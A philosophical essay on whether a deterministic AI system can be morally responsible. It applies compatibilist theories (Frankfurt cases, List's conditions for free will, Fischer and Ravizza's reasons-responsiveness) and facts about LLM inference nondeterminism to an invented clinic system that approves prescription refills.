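# Can a deterministic AI system be responsible for what it does? Compatibilist theories and how to apply them

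## What compatibilists mean by responsibility and why determinism does not settle it

Compatibilism is the view that moral responsibility can exist even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. Incompatibilists deny this. The ancient Stoic philosopher Chrysippus defended a form of compatibilism, and Hobbes and Hume later defended others. In their 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers who publish in English, David Bourget and David Chalmers found that 59% accept compatibilism or lean towards it.

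Philosophers developed compatibilist theories to judge human beings, but the conditions they set mostly concern what an agent is able to do and why it acted, and a machine might meet some of them. The candidate for responsibility here is a learned policy, a rule that a computer system acquires in training and that maps each input to an action. If the policy is deterministic, each complete input yields exactly one action, so the system could not have acted differently on the same input. Compatibilists hold that a person can deserve blame even if that person's actions were determined too. If they are right, determinism alone excuses neither the person nor the machine, and whether either is responsible depends on other facts about the act.

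In an invented example, the refill case, a clinic runs a deterministic system that reads a patient's record and approves or refuses requests for repeat prescriptions. The system approves a refill, and the drug harms the patient. Is the system responsible?

### Kinds of responsibility

A deterministic AI system is plainly responsible for what it does in some senses of the word. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, start with causal responsibility, the sense in which Hurricane Katrina was responsible for the destruction of New Orleans. Anything that causes an outcome is responsible for it in this sense, including the refill system if its approval was among the causes of the harm. Role responsibility, a notion from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, consists of the duties that come with a post. Caruso and Pereboom give the example of an AI that locates and detonates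 landmines, which is responsible for that task much as a bridge inspector is responsible for inspecting bridges. Civil liability is a legal obligation to pay for damage, and it can fall on someone who meant no harm. In the refill case, it would presumably fall on the clinic or the manufacturer.

Someone can have all of these and still not be a fit target for praise or blame. An infant who is sick on a shirt causes the damage, but we don't think the infant did wrong. Moral responsibility is what else is needed for blame to make sense, and philosophers now commonly split it into attributability, answerability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it reflects the agent's character or deeper self. An agent is answerable for an act when the act connects with the agent's capacity to judge what is worth doing, so that others can properly ask "Why did you decide to do that?"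 and expect a justification. An agent is accountable for an act when resentment, indignation or punishment would be an appropriate response.

A person's emotional commitments sometimes produce an act without involving their judgment about reasons. In the philosopher David Shoemaker's view, such an act reflects on the person, but they are not answerable for it. Philosophers disagree about whether attributing an act to someone is enough to hold them to account for it. Matthew Talbert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, describes a group of "attributionists" who think it is enough, provided the act is attributable to the person in the right way. An attributionist would therefore apply only that condition to the refill system, while most of their critics would require at least one more.

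The free will debate gets heated over accountability because accountability is tied to desert. Caruso and Pereboom define basic desert as deserving the harm of blame or punishment just because one acted wrongly, given that one knew or should have known that the act was wrong. This desert is basic because it needs no further justification, such as deterrence or the wrongdoer's improvement. Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas keep the language of desert but justify the practice as a whole by its good effects, which makes the desert non-basic. Caruso and Pereboom think that no human being has ever deserved anything in the basic sense, though they keep answerability and the forward-looking parts of blame. So someone who concludes that the refill system lacks basic desert may not be distinguishing it from humans, because they may think that nobody has basic desert.

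The older compatibilist literature also contains a much less demanding notion of responsibility. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking where punishment or reward would have to act to change future conduct. It takes little argument to show that a system its makers can retrain comes close to meeting this standard. Most philosophers have since found the standard too weak. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is directed at a particular agent for a past wrong, whereas a policy of influencing conduct applies to anyone it might influence. The theories that matter for the refill case are accounts of the more demanding notion.

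### Control and knowledge

Most theorists agree on two core conditions for moral responsibility, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The control condition requires the agent to have the right sort of control over what it does, which force and coercion take away. The epistemic condition requires the agent to know certain things, such as what it is doing and which moral reasons bear on the act.

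Philosophers disagree about exactly what the agent must know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes two main debates, over whether a blameworthy wrongdoer must be aware of doing wrong and whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them. Talbert illustrates the second with someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion and had good control over their hand, but blaming them for it seems wrong. A refill system that approved a dangerous drug because nobody had entered the relevant test result might have a similar excuse.

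Some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition. Separating them is useful here because determinism threatens control far more obviously than knowledge. An agent whose actions are determined can know as much as any other agent. Franklin (2016) notes in a review of Carolina Sartorio's book *Causation and Free Will* that Sartorio also separates the two, using "freedom" for the metaphysical part of responsibility and setting the epistemic part aside.

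### The argument from determinism

Determinism about the whole world is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The best-known argument for incompatibilism starts from this definition.

1. A person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. (This is the principle of alternative possibilities, or PAP.)
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
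3. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for anything.

Everyday excuses support PAP, since "I couldn't help it" usually works if it is true. Incompatibilists generally defend the second premise with the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen gave its standard form in 1983. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. David Lewis replied that the argument conflates different senses in which the laws are not up to us. Sartorio points to another assumption in it. She told Marshall in *An Actual Sequence View of Freedom* that the past looks threatening only because we have no causal control over it. If we could travel back and influence those remote events, it would be much less worrying that they determine our acts.

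The conclusion does follow from the premises, so a compatibilist has to give up one of them. Both have been tried, by different people.

G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer, following Hobbes and Hume, challenged the second premise with an analysis of "could have done otherwise". On their conditional analysis, I could have done otherwise if I would have done otherwise had I chosen to. That can be true in a deterministic world, because it concerns what would have happened if the past had been a little different. The standard counterexample is compulsion. Someone with an overwhelming urge might well have acted differently if they had chosen to, but the urge prevents them from making that choice, so it seems clear that they could not have done otherwise. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have since offered improved versions. Vihvelin treats the ability as a bundle of dispositions that an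 agent keeps even while not using them, as a bilingual person keeps the ability to speak French while speaking English. Randolph Clarke has criticised these accounts.

A machine easily satisfies the crude version of the ability to do otherwise. The refill system might have refused if the patient's record had been different, and a thermostat might have responded differently if the room had been at another temperature. If the ability required nothing more, a great many devices would have it, which suggests that such a conditional needs much more structure before it can support any claim of responsibility.

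The other group of compatibilists, which includes Harry Frankfurt, John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Sartorio, rejects PAP and holds that responsibility does not depend on the ability to do otherwise.

### Frank, Furt and the neuroscientist

The case against PAP comes from a 1969 paper by Frankfurt. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and stands ready to force him, but Jones does it unprompted. Philosophers call examples with this structure Frankfurt cases. In Sartorio's version, Frank is deliberating about whether to shoot Furt. Unknown to Frank, a neuroscientist is monitoring his brain. The neuroscientist can reliably predict what Frank is about to choose and can manipulate his brain to guarantee that he shoots, but will intervene only if Frank is not going to choose to shoot on his own. Frank chooses to shoot for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist does not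 intervene.

Frank could not have avoided shooting Furt, yet he seems fully responsible. Blaming the neuroscientist would be a strange defence, since the neuroscientist did nothing. If Frank is responsible despite having no alternative, PAP is false.

Sartorio then asks what explains the second judgment. In a version of the story without the neuroscientist, Frank deliberates as before, has the same grievances and pulls the same trigger. If anyone ever acts freely, Frank does in this version. The causes of the shooting appear to be the same in both versions, so it is natural to conclude that Frank is equally free in both because the act came about in the same way. This is the actual-sequence view, on which responsibility for an act depends on how the act actually came about and not on whether the agent had alternatives. Sartorio holds a strict form of this view, in which two acts with the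 same causal history must be equally free.

Frankfurt also explained why PAP seems true, as Sartorio described when she spoke to Marshall. In ordinary cases of coercion, such as a robbery, the threat both removes the victim's alternatives and drives the victim to hand over the money. We excuse the victim because of how the act came about, but we assume it is because the victim had no alternatives. In Frankfurt cases, these two effects have separate causes. The neuroscientist removes Frank's alternatives, while Frank's own reasons produce the act.

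Suppose the clinic had installed a second program that would override any refusal by the refill system and send the approval anyway. The second program never runs, because the refill system approves the refill by itself. An assessor who accepts the lesson of Frank and Furt should ignore the second program and judge the approval by what actually led to it.

Actual-sequence theorists disagree about what counts as part of "how the act came about." Fischer and Ravizza include how the process that produced the act would have behaved in other circumstances, while Sartorio includes only actual causes. Franklin agrees that Sartorio's view gives a simple explanation of why an intervener who never acts is irrelevant, but doubts that her claims about causation fit the Frankfurt cases that motivate the view.

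### Where incompatibilists get off

Incompatibilists can still resist this argument. David Widerker and Carl Ginet pose a dilemma for anyone who uses a Frankfurt case, based on how the neuroscientist knows what Frank will choose. If he sees something in Frank's brain that causally guarantees the choice, then determinism holds, at least in the relevant part of the story, and an incompatibilist will not grant that Frank is responsible. If nothing guarantees the choice, Frank might still have chosen otherwise, so the example has not removed his alternatives. Alfred Mele and David Robb, David Hunt, and Derk Pereboom have each built more elaborate cases to avoid this second problem. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* includes a further doubt, that Jones keeps a slight alternative even in the basic example, because he could have given Black a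 sign that he was not going to act, and then he would have acted because of Black and not on his own.

A deterministic policy's input fixes its output, so anyone who offers a Frankfurt case about such a system faces the first horn of the dilemma. A deeper difficulty is that the neuroscientist never intervenes, whereas if determinism holds, the past and the laws of nature both remove the alternatives and produce the act. In that respect determinism looks more like the robber than the neuroscientist. A Frankfurt case shows at most that lacking alternatives does not by itself excuse an agent. Being determined might still excuse the agent for some other reason.

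Frankfurt answered in 2006 that making an act unavoidable is different from bringing it about. Determinism may make my act unavoidable, but I may still do it because I want to. When a person acts for their own reasons, Frankfurt thought, whether they had alternatives is "quite irrelevant". Many incompatibilists reply that the problem is where those reasons came from. They hold that an agent is responsible only if it is the ultimate source of what it does, and that a determined agent never is. A related argument, the manipulation argument, compares determined agents with agents whose choices someone else planned. Sartorio responds that the demand for an ultimate source assumes what is in dispute, but she admits that pointing this out does not weaken the intuition in people who have it.

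The two sides appear to be at a standoff, which the 59% survey result does not resolve. Incompatibilists reject the compatibilist approach, and most would stop assessing the refill system at this point. Those who believe that human choices are undetermined can still blame people, but Pereboom thinks that nobody is responsible in the basic-desert sense, whether or not determinism is true. The compatibilist arguments do establish that if a determined human can be responsible, then determinism alone does not excuse a machine, and any excuse must rest on something else about it.

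### Reasons as facts and as states of mind

Frank acts for reasons of his own, and much of the argument now depends on what that means. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act, and a motivating reason is one that moves the agent. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a reason is. Suppose the patient's kidneys are failing, which makes the drug dangerous for her. On one view, the reason to refuse the refill is the fact that her kidneys are failing, whether or not anyone has noticed. On the other view, which goes back to Donald Davidson, the reasons for which someone acts are states of the agent's mind, a belief paired with a desire. Here they would be the belief that the drug would harm her and the desire that she come to no harm.

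For most human cases the difference hardly matters, because people usually believe the facts they respond to. It matters a lot once the reasons are missing. There are at least three ways in which failing kidneys might play no part in stopping the refill:

- Her kidneys are healthy, so the fact does not obtain.
- Her kidneys are failing, but nobody has entered it in the record.
- The record includes it, and nothing in the system registers it.

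If reasons are facts, the reason is absent only in the first situation, but if they are states of mind, it is absent in all three, because the system never has anything like the belief. The assessor may well also judge the three situations differently, since ignorance might be an excuse in the second and the third looks like a defect in the system.

"Absent reason" therefore means here a consideration that would have counted against the act but was either not the case or not available to the agent. This definition covers the first two situations but not the third, where the consideration was available and the system missed it. Saying that a computer system has "beliefs" would also assume a good deal, so it is safer to ask whether the fact was in the input and whether anything inside the system tracked it.

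Someone who accepts the compatibilist starting point and has to judge the refill system would then need to answer these questions, in this order:

1. What is the agent, what exactly did it do, and in what sense was it determined to do it?
2. Would the process that produced the approval have responded if there had been other reasons?
3. Which reasons, and which absences of reasons, actually moved it, and how could anyone find that out from outside?
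4. Does the way its makers designed and trained it take away responsibility that it would otherwise have?
5. Is it the kind of thing that blame can fit?
6. Does any responsibility for the approval carry over to the harm, and how much of it belongs to the people involved?

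## Fixing the agent, the act and the sense in which the system is deterministic

We can write the refill system's policy as a function π. If *x* stands for everything the system receives, including the patient's record and the request, its action π(*x*) is either "approve" or "refuse".

Calling this policy deterministic is a much weaker claim than calling the whole world deterministic. A deterministic policy could run in a universe full of chance events, which would affect the inputs it received but not what it did with them. Whether the claim is true depends on what we count as the input. If we leave something out of *x*, the system may seem to respond differently to the same input. This happens easily with language models, which produce the text in chatbots and many AI agents.

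### From scores to an action

Suppose the refill system is built around a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called the decoder uses these scores to select one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example in which a customer-support agent has only four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax converts each score *z* into a probability:

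*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the formula spreads the probability. At *T* = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At *T* = 0.5 the first rises to 0.869.

Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so this agent would look up the order every time. "Temperature zero" usually means greedy decoding, because the sampling formula divides by the temperature and is undefined at zero.

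With sampling, the decoder instead draws a number between 0 and 1 and selects the option whose range contains it. A number up to 0.637 selects the order lookup, one from there to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on, so a draw of 0.7 would escalate the case. The draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed and produces numbers that look random. With the same seed and everything else equal, the decoder gets the same draws and selects the same tokens.

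A system that samples is therefore also a deterministic policy, provided that *x* includes the state of the random number generator. Seeded sampling only adds a number to the input, so if determinism excused the greedy system, it would excuse the sampling one too. This holds even though people sometimes feel that a little randomness must make a machine freer.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

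In practice, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though it should give the same one every time. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token scores highest when two scores are close. The model then generates the rest of its answer from a different text.

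*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a popular explanation for why the order of the additions changes between runs is mostly wrong. The explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The researchers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time.

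They traced the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. These routines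 were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after the researchers improved one of the routines.

The figure of 80 comes from one prompt with a long answer, so it isn't a general rate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar check on the smaller Qwen3-8B, using one prompt in five batch conditions. Only the batch of eight identical prompts gave a different output from the prompt run alone, and the difference began at token 58. A system has more chances to diverge when it writes pages of reasoning before answering than when it answers with a single word.

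The server is still deterministic, because it gives exactly the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. Other users' requests are part of the complete input, even though nobody would think of them as part of the question. This could be a problem for someone judging the refill system. If approval and refusal had nearly equal scores, the number of other patients requesting refills at that moment might have determined the decision, even though that number is no reason for or against giving this patient the drug.

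### What an exact replay needs

An assessor trying to learn how an approval came about will want to rerun the system, but a saved prompt and seed are often not enough to reproduce the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can noticeably change a model's responses. An AI agent that uses tools has further sources of variation, because a database or web page may have changed since the original run. Hydari and Iqbal classify the sources by where they enter the system, and their scheme suggests keeping the following record.

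| Where variation enters | What to record |
|---|---|
| Selecting tokens | Decoding method, temperature, state of the random number generator |
| Computing scores | Exact weights, software versions, numerical precision, type and number of GPUs, batch |
| Assembling the model's input | The full text the model received, including instructions, retrieved documents, memory and available tools |
| Turning text into an action | Software version, validation rules, retries, timeouts |
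| Using tools | Every result that a tool returned, and when |

A clinic that rents a model from a commercial provider usually can't see what else was in the batch. It could run the request many times and count the approvals. That would show how the system tends to behave on this record, but not how this particular approval came about.

An exact replay gives the assessor a fixed starting point for experiments, but it doesn't explain the approval. If the assessor changes one line of the record and the system then refuses, they can attribute the refusal to that change only if the unchanged record reliably produces an approval.

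### Which thing approved the refill?

One candidate for the agent is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Hundreds of clinics may use identical weights, and the weights do nothing until a computer runs them. If they were the agent, they would have made every approval in every clinic, however different the clinics' instructions were.

Another candidate is a running instance, meaning one run of the model on one request. An instance at least exists at a definite time and place. But it ends when the request does, so if it deserved blame, nothing would be left to blame. It also produces only text, and other software has to turn that text into an approval and send it to the pharmacy.

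For most purposes, the model together with its instructions, memory and tools is a better candidate for the agent. This larger system can approve a refill, and it persists from one request to the next. The philosopher Christian List takes a similar view in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024). He thinks that if an AI system has free will, it belongs to the whole system and not to the computer underneath, just as we say that a person has free will and not that the person's brain does. He compares the system with the computer, so his view doesn't settle exactly where the system ends.

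The choice of agent affects what counts as the policy. The clinic's instructions are part of the input if the agent is the weights, but part of the policy if the agent is the whole system. In the second case, rewriting the instructions changes how the agent responds to the same patient.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm would draw the boundary even wider. He argues that we should think of AI systems as partners in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage, because the systems don't act independently of people. List replies that a system can be an agent while it is active, somewhat like an animal that hibernates the rest of the time. List seems right about this. A pharmacist also waits for requests and is still the one who dispenses the drugs. But this reply doesn't answer Nyholm's point about supervision, which matters for how much of the responsibility belongs to the people involved.

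The assessor also has to say what the act was. Hydari and Iqbal separate the tokens a model produces from the action that software extracts from them, and the action from its consequences. "Approved" and "Refill approved" are different texts but the same act. The harm to the patient is a consequence of the act, and someone might be responsible for one but not the other.

### "A machine that had no choice"

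Having fixed the agent and the act, we can ask whether determinism means that the system had no choice. In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, an article for The Conversation, Danks and Kirby (2024) describe a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian. They note that its code and sensor data dictate its behaviour, and write, "It seems odd to morally judge a machine that had no choice."

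This sounds like their verdict only when it is quoted alone. In the next paragraph they give the compatibilist reply, that many modern philosophers think rational agents can be responsible for completely predetermined actions, "whether by neuroscience or by code". They doubt that the taxi is such an agent because they think it almost certainly lacks capacities such as the ability to shape its own values. This objection is about what the taxi can do, and it would apply equally to an indeterministic taxi.

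Danks and Kirby borrow a medieval distinction between intellect, which works out the possible actions, and will, which selects among them. If the developer wrote an explicit rule for crosswalks, they say, the taxi's behaviour there comes from its "intellect" and the developer is responsible. If the taxi meets an oddly painted crosswalk that nobody planned for, they say its response comes mainly from its "will" and the taxi is responsible. But a learned response to an odd crosswalk can be just as determined as a written rule. Their distinction depends on how much the developer specified, so someone could accept or reject it whatever they thought about determinism.

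"It had no choice" has at least two meanings. It could mean that the complete input allowed only one action, which is true of any deterministic policy. It could also mean that the system never selected among options, which is true of a falling rock but much less obviously true of a system that compares several actions and carries out the one it ranks highest. List tries to make this second meaning precise.

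### List's three conditions

List defines free will by three conditions, which he takes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Intentional agency:** the entity can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** the entity sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** the entity's intentional states are what make the difference to its actions.

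He adds a test for whether a system meets them. A system passes if viewing it as an agent with choices and control over its actions is "explanatorily indispensable", meaning that we couldn't adequately understand and predict its behaviour without doing so. He thinks humans pass, because economics, history and everyday life would all need radically different explanations if we stopped treating people as agents who choose.

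List agrees with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that whether AI systems have beliefs is largely an empirical question. A sceptic can point out that language models give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. But training a model to predict text might produce internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate representation of the world helps with prediction.

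The second condition is the hard one for a deterministic system to meet. Unlike Frankfurt and Sartorio, List thinks that free will requires alternatives. He says that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. In a computer, the microlevel consists of binary operations, and the macrolevel consists of the system's beliefs, goals and options. Many microstates can realise the same macrostate.

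Suppose four microstates realise the macrostate in which the refill system takes the patient to be stable and is considering her request. Under the rules of the computation, two lead to approval and two to refusal. Each microstate has only one possible successor, so the system is deterministic at the microlevel, but both approval and refusal are possible from the macrostate. More generally, an outcome is possible from a macrostate if at least one microstate that realises the macrostate leads to that outcome. List holds that the macrolevel is the level that matters for free will, because agents and choices appear there.

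An incompatibilist will object that the system was in one particular microstate, which led to approval, and that grouping it with other microstates just ignores information. List would answer that we also describe people's choices without mentioning individual neurons. He is right that "possible" is relative to a level of description, but it takes very little for an alternative to be possible in this sense. When Qwen3-235B gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" on most runs and "New York City" on a few, both continuations were possible given anything we would normally say about its goals and beliefs. Nobody would call that a free choice, since the difference came from the arithmetic.

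So the third condition has to do a lot of the work. In List's account, a mental state makes the difference to an action if two things are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, the agent would still have performed the action in other similar circumstances.

In his example, I raise my arm in a committee vote because I intend to vote yes. Without that intention I would have kept my arm down, but I would still have raised it if I had the same intention and my neurons had been in a slightly different state. For the refill system, we would need to find an internal state that represents the drug as safe for this patient, and show that the system approves the refill when it is in that state and doesn't otherwise. The Feynman variation fails this test because nothing that we would call an intention made the difference.

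### Chess computers, thermostats and ignorant observers

An obvious worry about List's account is that it applies to too many systems. A chess computer considers its legal moves, scores them with an objective function and plays the best one, which sounds like choosing. Even a thermostat could be said to "choose" whether to turn on the heating, depending on whether it "believes" the room is too cold.

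List replies that we can explain both devices without treating them as agents. We can describe the chess computer as a system whose states are board positions, with a function that takes each position to exactly one next position. This description mentions no choices or goals, and it seems to explain the behaviour as well as one that does. Since we don't need the language of choice, he thinks attributing free will to the chess computer would be an over-interpretation. If an AI system were too complex for any such explanation, we would have the same grounds for treating it as a choosing agent as we have for humans.

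This works better for the thermostat than for the chess computer. The thermostat's whole rule is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it. To state the chess computer's rule, we would have to go through an astronomical number of positions or else say that it plays whichever move maximises the objective function. List concedes in a footnote that if the rule has to mention the objective function, we may not have eliminated the language of choice. On that reading, the chess computer might pass the test.

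It is also unclear whose explanation counts. An engineer with the weights and a full log can predict every output of the refill system by running it, without attributing any beliefs to it. A receptionist can't do this and has to think about what the system is trying to achieve. If indispensability depends on what the observer knows, the same approval is free for the receptionist but not for the engineer, and the system could lose its free will when someone publishes a better method for analysing it.

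The worry also applies to Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher who drew on Dennett's and List's ideas to examine two agents powered by language models. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he found they met all three conditions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* quotes him describing the test from an outside observer's perspective. He says something has free will if we must assume that it makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour. Whether we "must" assume this seems to depend on what other methods we have for understanding it.

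List's work suggests a decent answer, that predicting an action is different from explaining it. By running the model, the engineer learns that it will approve the refill but not what would have made it refuse. Software engineers who know how the circuits work still think in terms of programs, because that lets them see which changes would matter. If the refill system has a state that represents the drug as safe, and its approvals depend on that state, the engineer needs to know about it as much as the receptionist does. But the answer is only as good as the evidence for such a state, and finding it useful to talk as if the system had beliefs would not be enough.

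List's wording has also softened. In the abstract of the paper's final version, List (2025) asks whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to view the system as an agent, and no longer whether viewing it that way is indispensable. This makes the engineer less of a problem, because there can be good reasons for a description even when another one is available. But anyone playing against the chess computer has good reasons to think about what it is trying to do, so that case becomes more of a problem.

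Passing either test would not make the refill system morally responsible. List treats free will as a descriptive notion and moral responsibility as a partly normative one. He holds that free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes the capacity for moral cognition. He thinks non-human animals arguably have the agency needed for free will but lack this capacity. Some critics think his account of free will is itself incomplete. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. These findings count against List's claim to capture key features of the commonsense notion of free will, though they don't show that we need the commonsense notion for judging responsibility.

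### The refill case in detail

In the invented refill case, the candidate agent is a language model together with the clinic's instructions, access to patient records and a tool for issuing decisions. It runs on the clinic's own computers with greedy decoding and arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. The clinic keeps a complete log, so it can replay the request with the unchanged record and get the same approval every time.

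The patient's kidneys are failing, which is one of 12 possible reasons to withhold this drug. A nurse recorded the kidney failure in a free-text note, but nobody copied it into the part of the record meant for test results. The model received the note along with everything else, so the reason was available, but the system missed it.

The other 11 reasons are absent because none is true of this patient. She isn't pregnant or allergic to the drug, and she has no liver disease, history of misuse or earlier bad reaction. She takes no medicine that interacts with the drug and has no duplicate prescription from another clinic. Her dose is within the safe limit, her blood tests are up to date, she hasn't asked for the refill too early, and her doctor hasn't told her to stop.

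The clinic has also added a fixed rule for patients marked urgent, as this one is. After the model decides, a few lines of ordinary code check the record. If the patient is marked urgent and the model has refused the refill, the code changes the refusal to an approval. In this case the model approved the refill, so the code changed nothing.

The rule is a backup, like the neuroscientist in Frank's story. If we count it as part of the agent, List's account implies that the agent had no causal control over the approval, because the approval would have gone out even without the state that represented the drug as safe.

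If we leave the rule outside the agent, the agent's act is the model's decision, which might have been different with a different record. There is a good case for drawing the line there, since the rule doesn't evaluate anything and the clinic wrote all of it. But someone checking whether the clinic's software is safe to use should include the rule.

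## Testing how the system would respond to other reasons

Since the clinic can replay the refill request exactly, it can change one line of the record and see whether the system still approves. The result would matter to many compatibilists, who think the control that responsibility requires is a capacity to respond to reasons.

The best-known theory of this kind comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They distinguish regulative control, which requires genuine alternatives, from guidance control, which an agent can have without alternatives if it steers its behaviour in a certain way. They argue that responsibility requires only guidance control. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out the definition: an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately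 reasons-responsive mechanism.

The mechanism is the process that actually produced the action. Fischer and Ravizza talk about mechanisms because of Frankfurt cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. He would normally put it down if Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar, but Jerry Garcia, in the neuroscientist's role, would make him keep playing the banjo even if Hendrix asked. Zappa seems to be playing freely, yet he doesn't seem responsive to reasons. Fischer's solution is to ask what the process in Zappa that led to the playing would have done if Hendrix had asked and Garcia had been out of the way. It would have led Zappa to pick up the guitar.

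The clinic's rule for urgent patients is in Garcia's position, so we can leave it out for now and test the model's own decisions.

### Eleven changes to the record

Suppose that a good pharmacist would withhold the drug for any one of the 12 reasons alone. One of them, the kidney failure, is already in the nurse's note. A tester adds the other 11 to the structured part of the record one at a time, removing each before adding the next.

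The model refuses in 8 of the 11 runs and approves in the other 3. When the patient's blood tests are out of date, or when she has asked for the refill too early, the model registers the problem and approves anyway. When she has a duplicate prescription from another clinic, nothing in the model registers it. (With a real system, it would take further experiments to tell a reason that the model ignored from one that it never noticed.)

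Fischer and Ravizza distinguish these two kinds of failure. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and behaviour. Someone who can't see that smoking is bad for her lacks receptivity, while someone who sees it but can't stop lacks reactivity. The model recognises 10 of the 11 reasons, which measures its receptivity, and acts on 8 of those 10, which measures its reactivity.

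The most demanding standard for how responsive a mechanism must be is strong responsiveness. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, given sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason and do otherwise because of it. The refill model fails this standard before the tester changes anything, because the state of the patient's kidneys was a sufficient reason to refuse and the model approved the refill. Anyone who acts against a sufficient reason also fails it, including weak-willed people who know better and do the wrong thing anyway. We still blame them, so responsibility can't require strong responsiveness.

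A mechanism is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible scenario where the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza used this standard in their first sketch of guidance control, then replaced it in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book. The refill model meets the standard with a single refusal. But so would a model that approved refills for allergic and pregnant patients and refused only if a pill cost more than a million dollars, and that model would hardly be in control of what it prescribes.

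Fischer and Ravizza settled on moderate responsiveness, which requires more receptivity than reactivity. A moderately responsive mechanism is:

- regularly receptive to reasons, some of which are moral reasons, and
- at least weakly reactive to reasons, which needn't be moral ones.

"Regularly" means that the scenarios in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate this with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise that $5 million is too much to pay, but not that $6 million is. Unless there is some explanation for this, her grasp of prices is too strange for us to hold her responsible for buying the ticket. Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing the agent afterwards to find out whether there is one.

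A tally of 10 out of 11 doesn't show that the model's pattern is understandable. The tester would also have to vary each reason, checking for example whether a model that refuses at three times the safe dose also refuses at four times, and whether one that recognises an allergy under the drug's generic name also recognises it under the brand name. A learned policy could fail one of these tests in a way that no pharmacist would. The missed duplicate prescription is less worrying, since Fischer and Ravizza say that the regularity needn't be absolute and that everyone makes mistakes.

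It is also unclear whether the model recognises moral reasons. The drug would injure the patient, which is a moral reason to refuse it. But the model might refuse allergic patients only because refusals usually followed allergy entries in its training data, with nothing inside it that registers the injury. A better test would use a danger that isn't on the clinic's list. For example, a note might say that the patient plans to give the pills to her toddler to make him sleep. A model that refused because of this would be responding to more than the list.

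If the model passes these further tests, it is moderately responsive. It is more reactive than Fischer and Ravizza require, since they ask for only one scenario in which it acts on a reason to do otherwise.

### What one refusal proves

Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to any sufficient reason to do otherwise, they say, it can react to all of them. On this view, the model could have reacted to the blood tests being out of date because it could react to an allergy. A reactivity of 8 out of 10 would also be no better than 1 out of 10.

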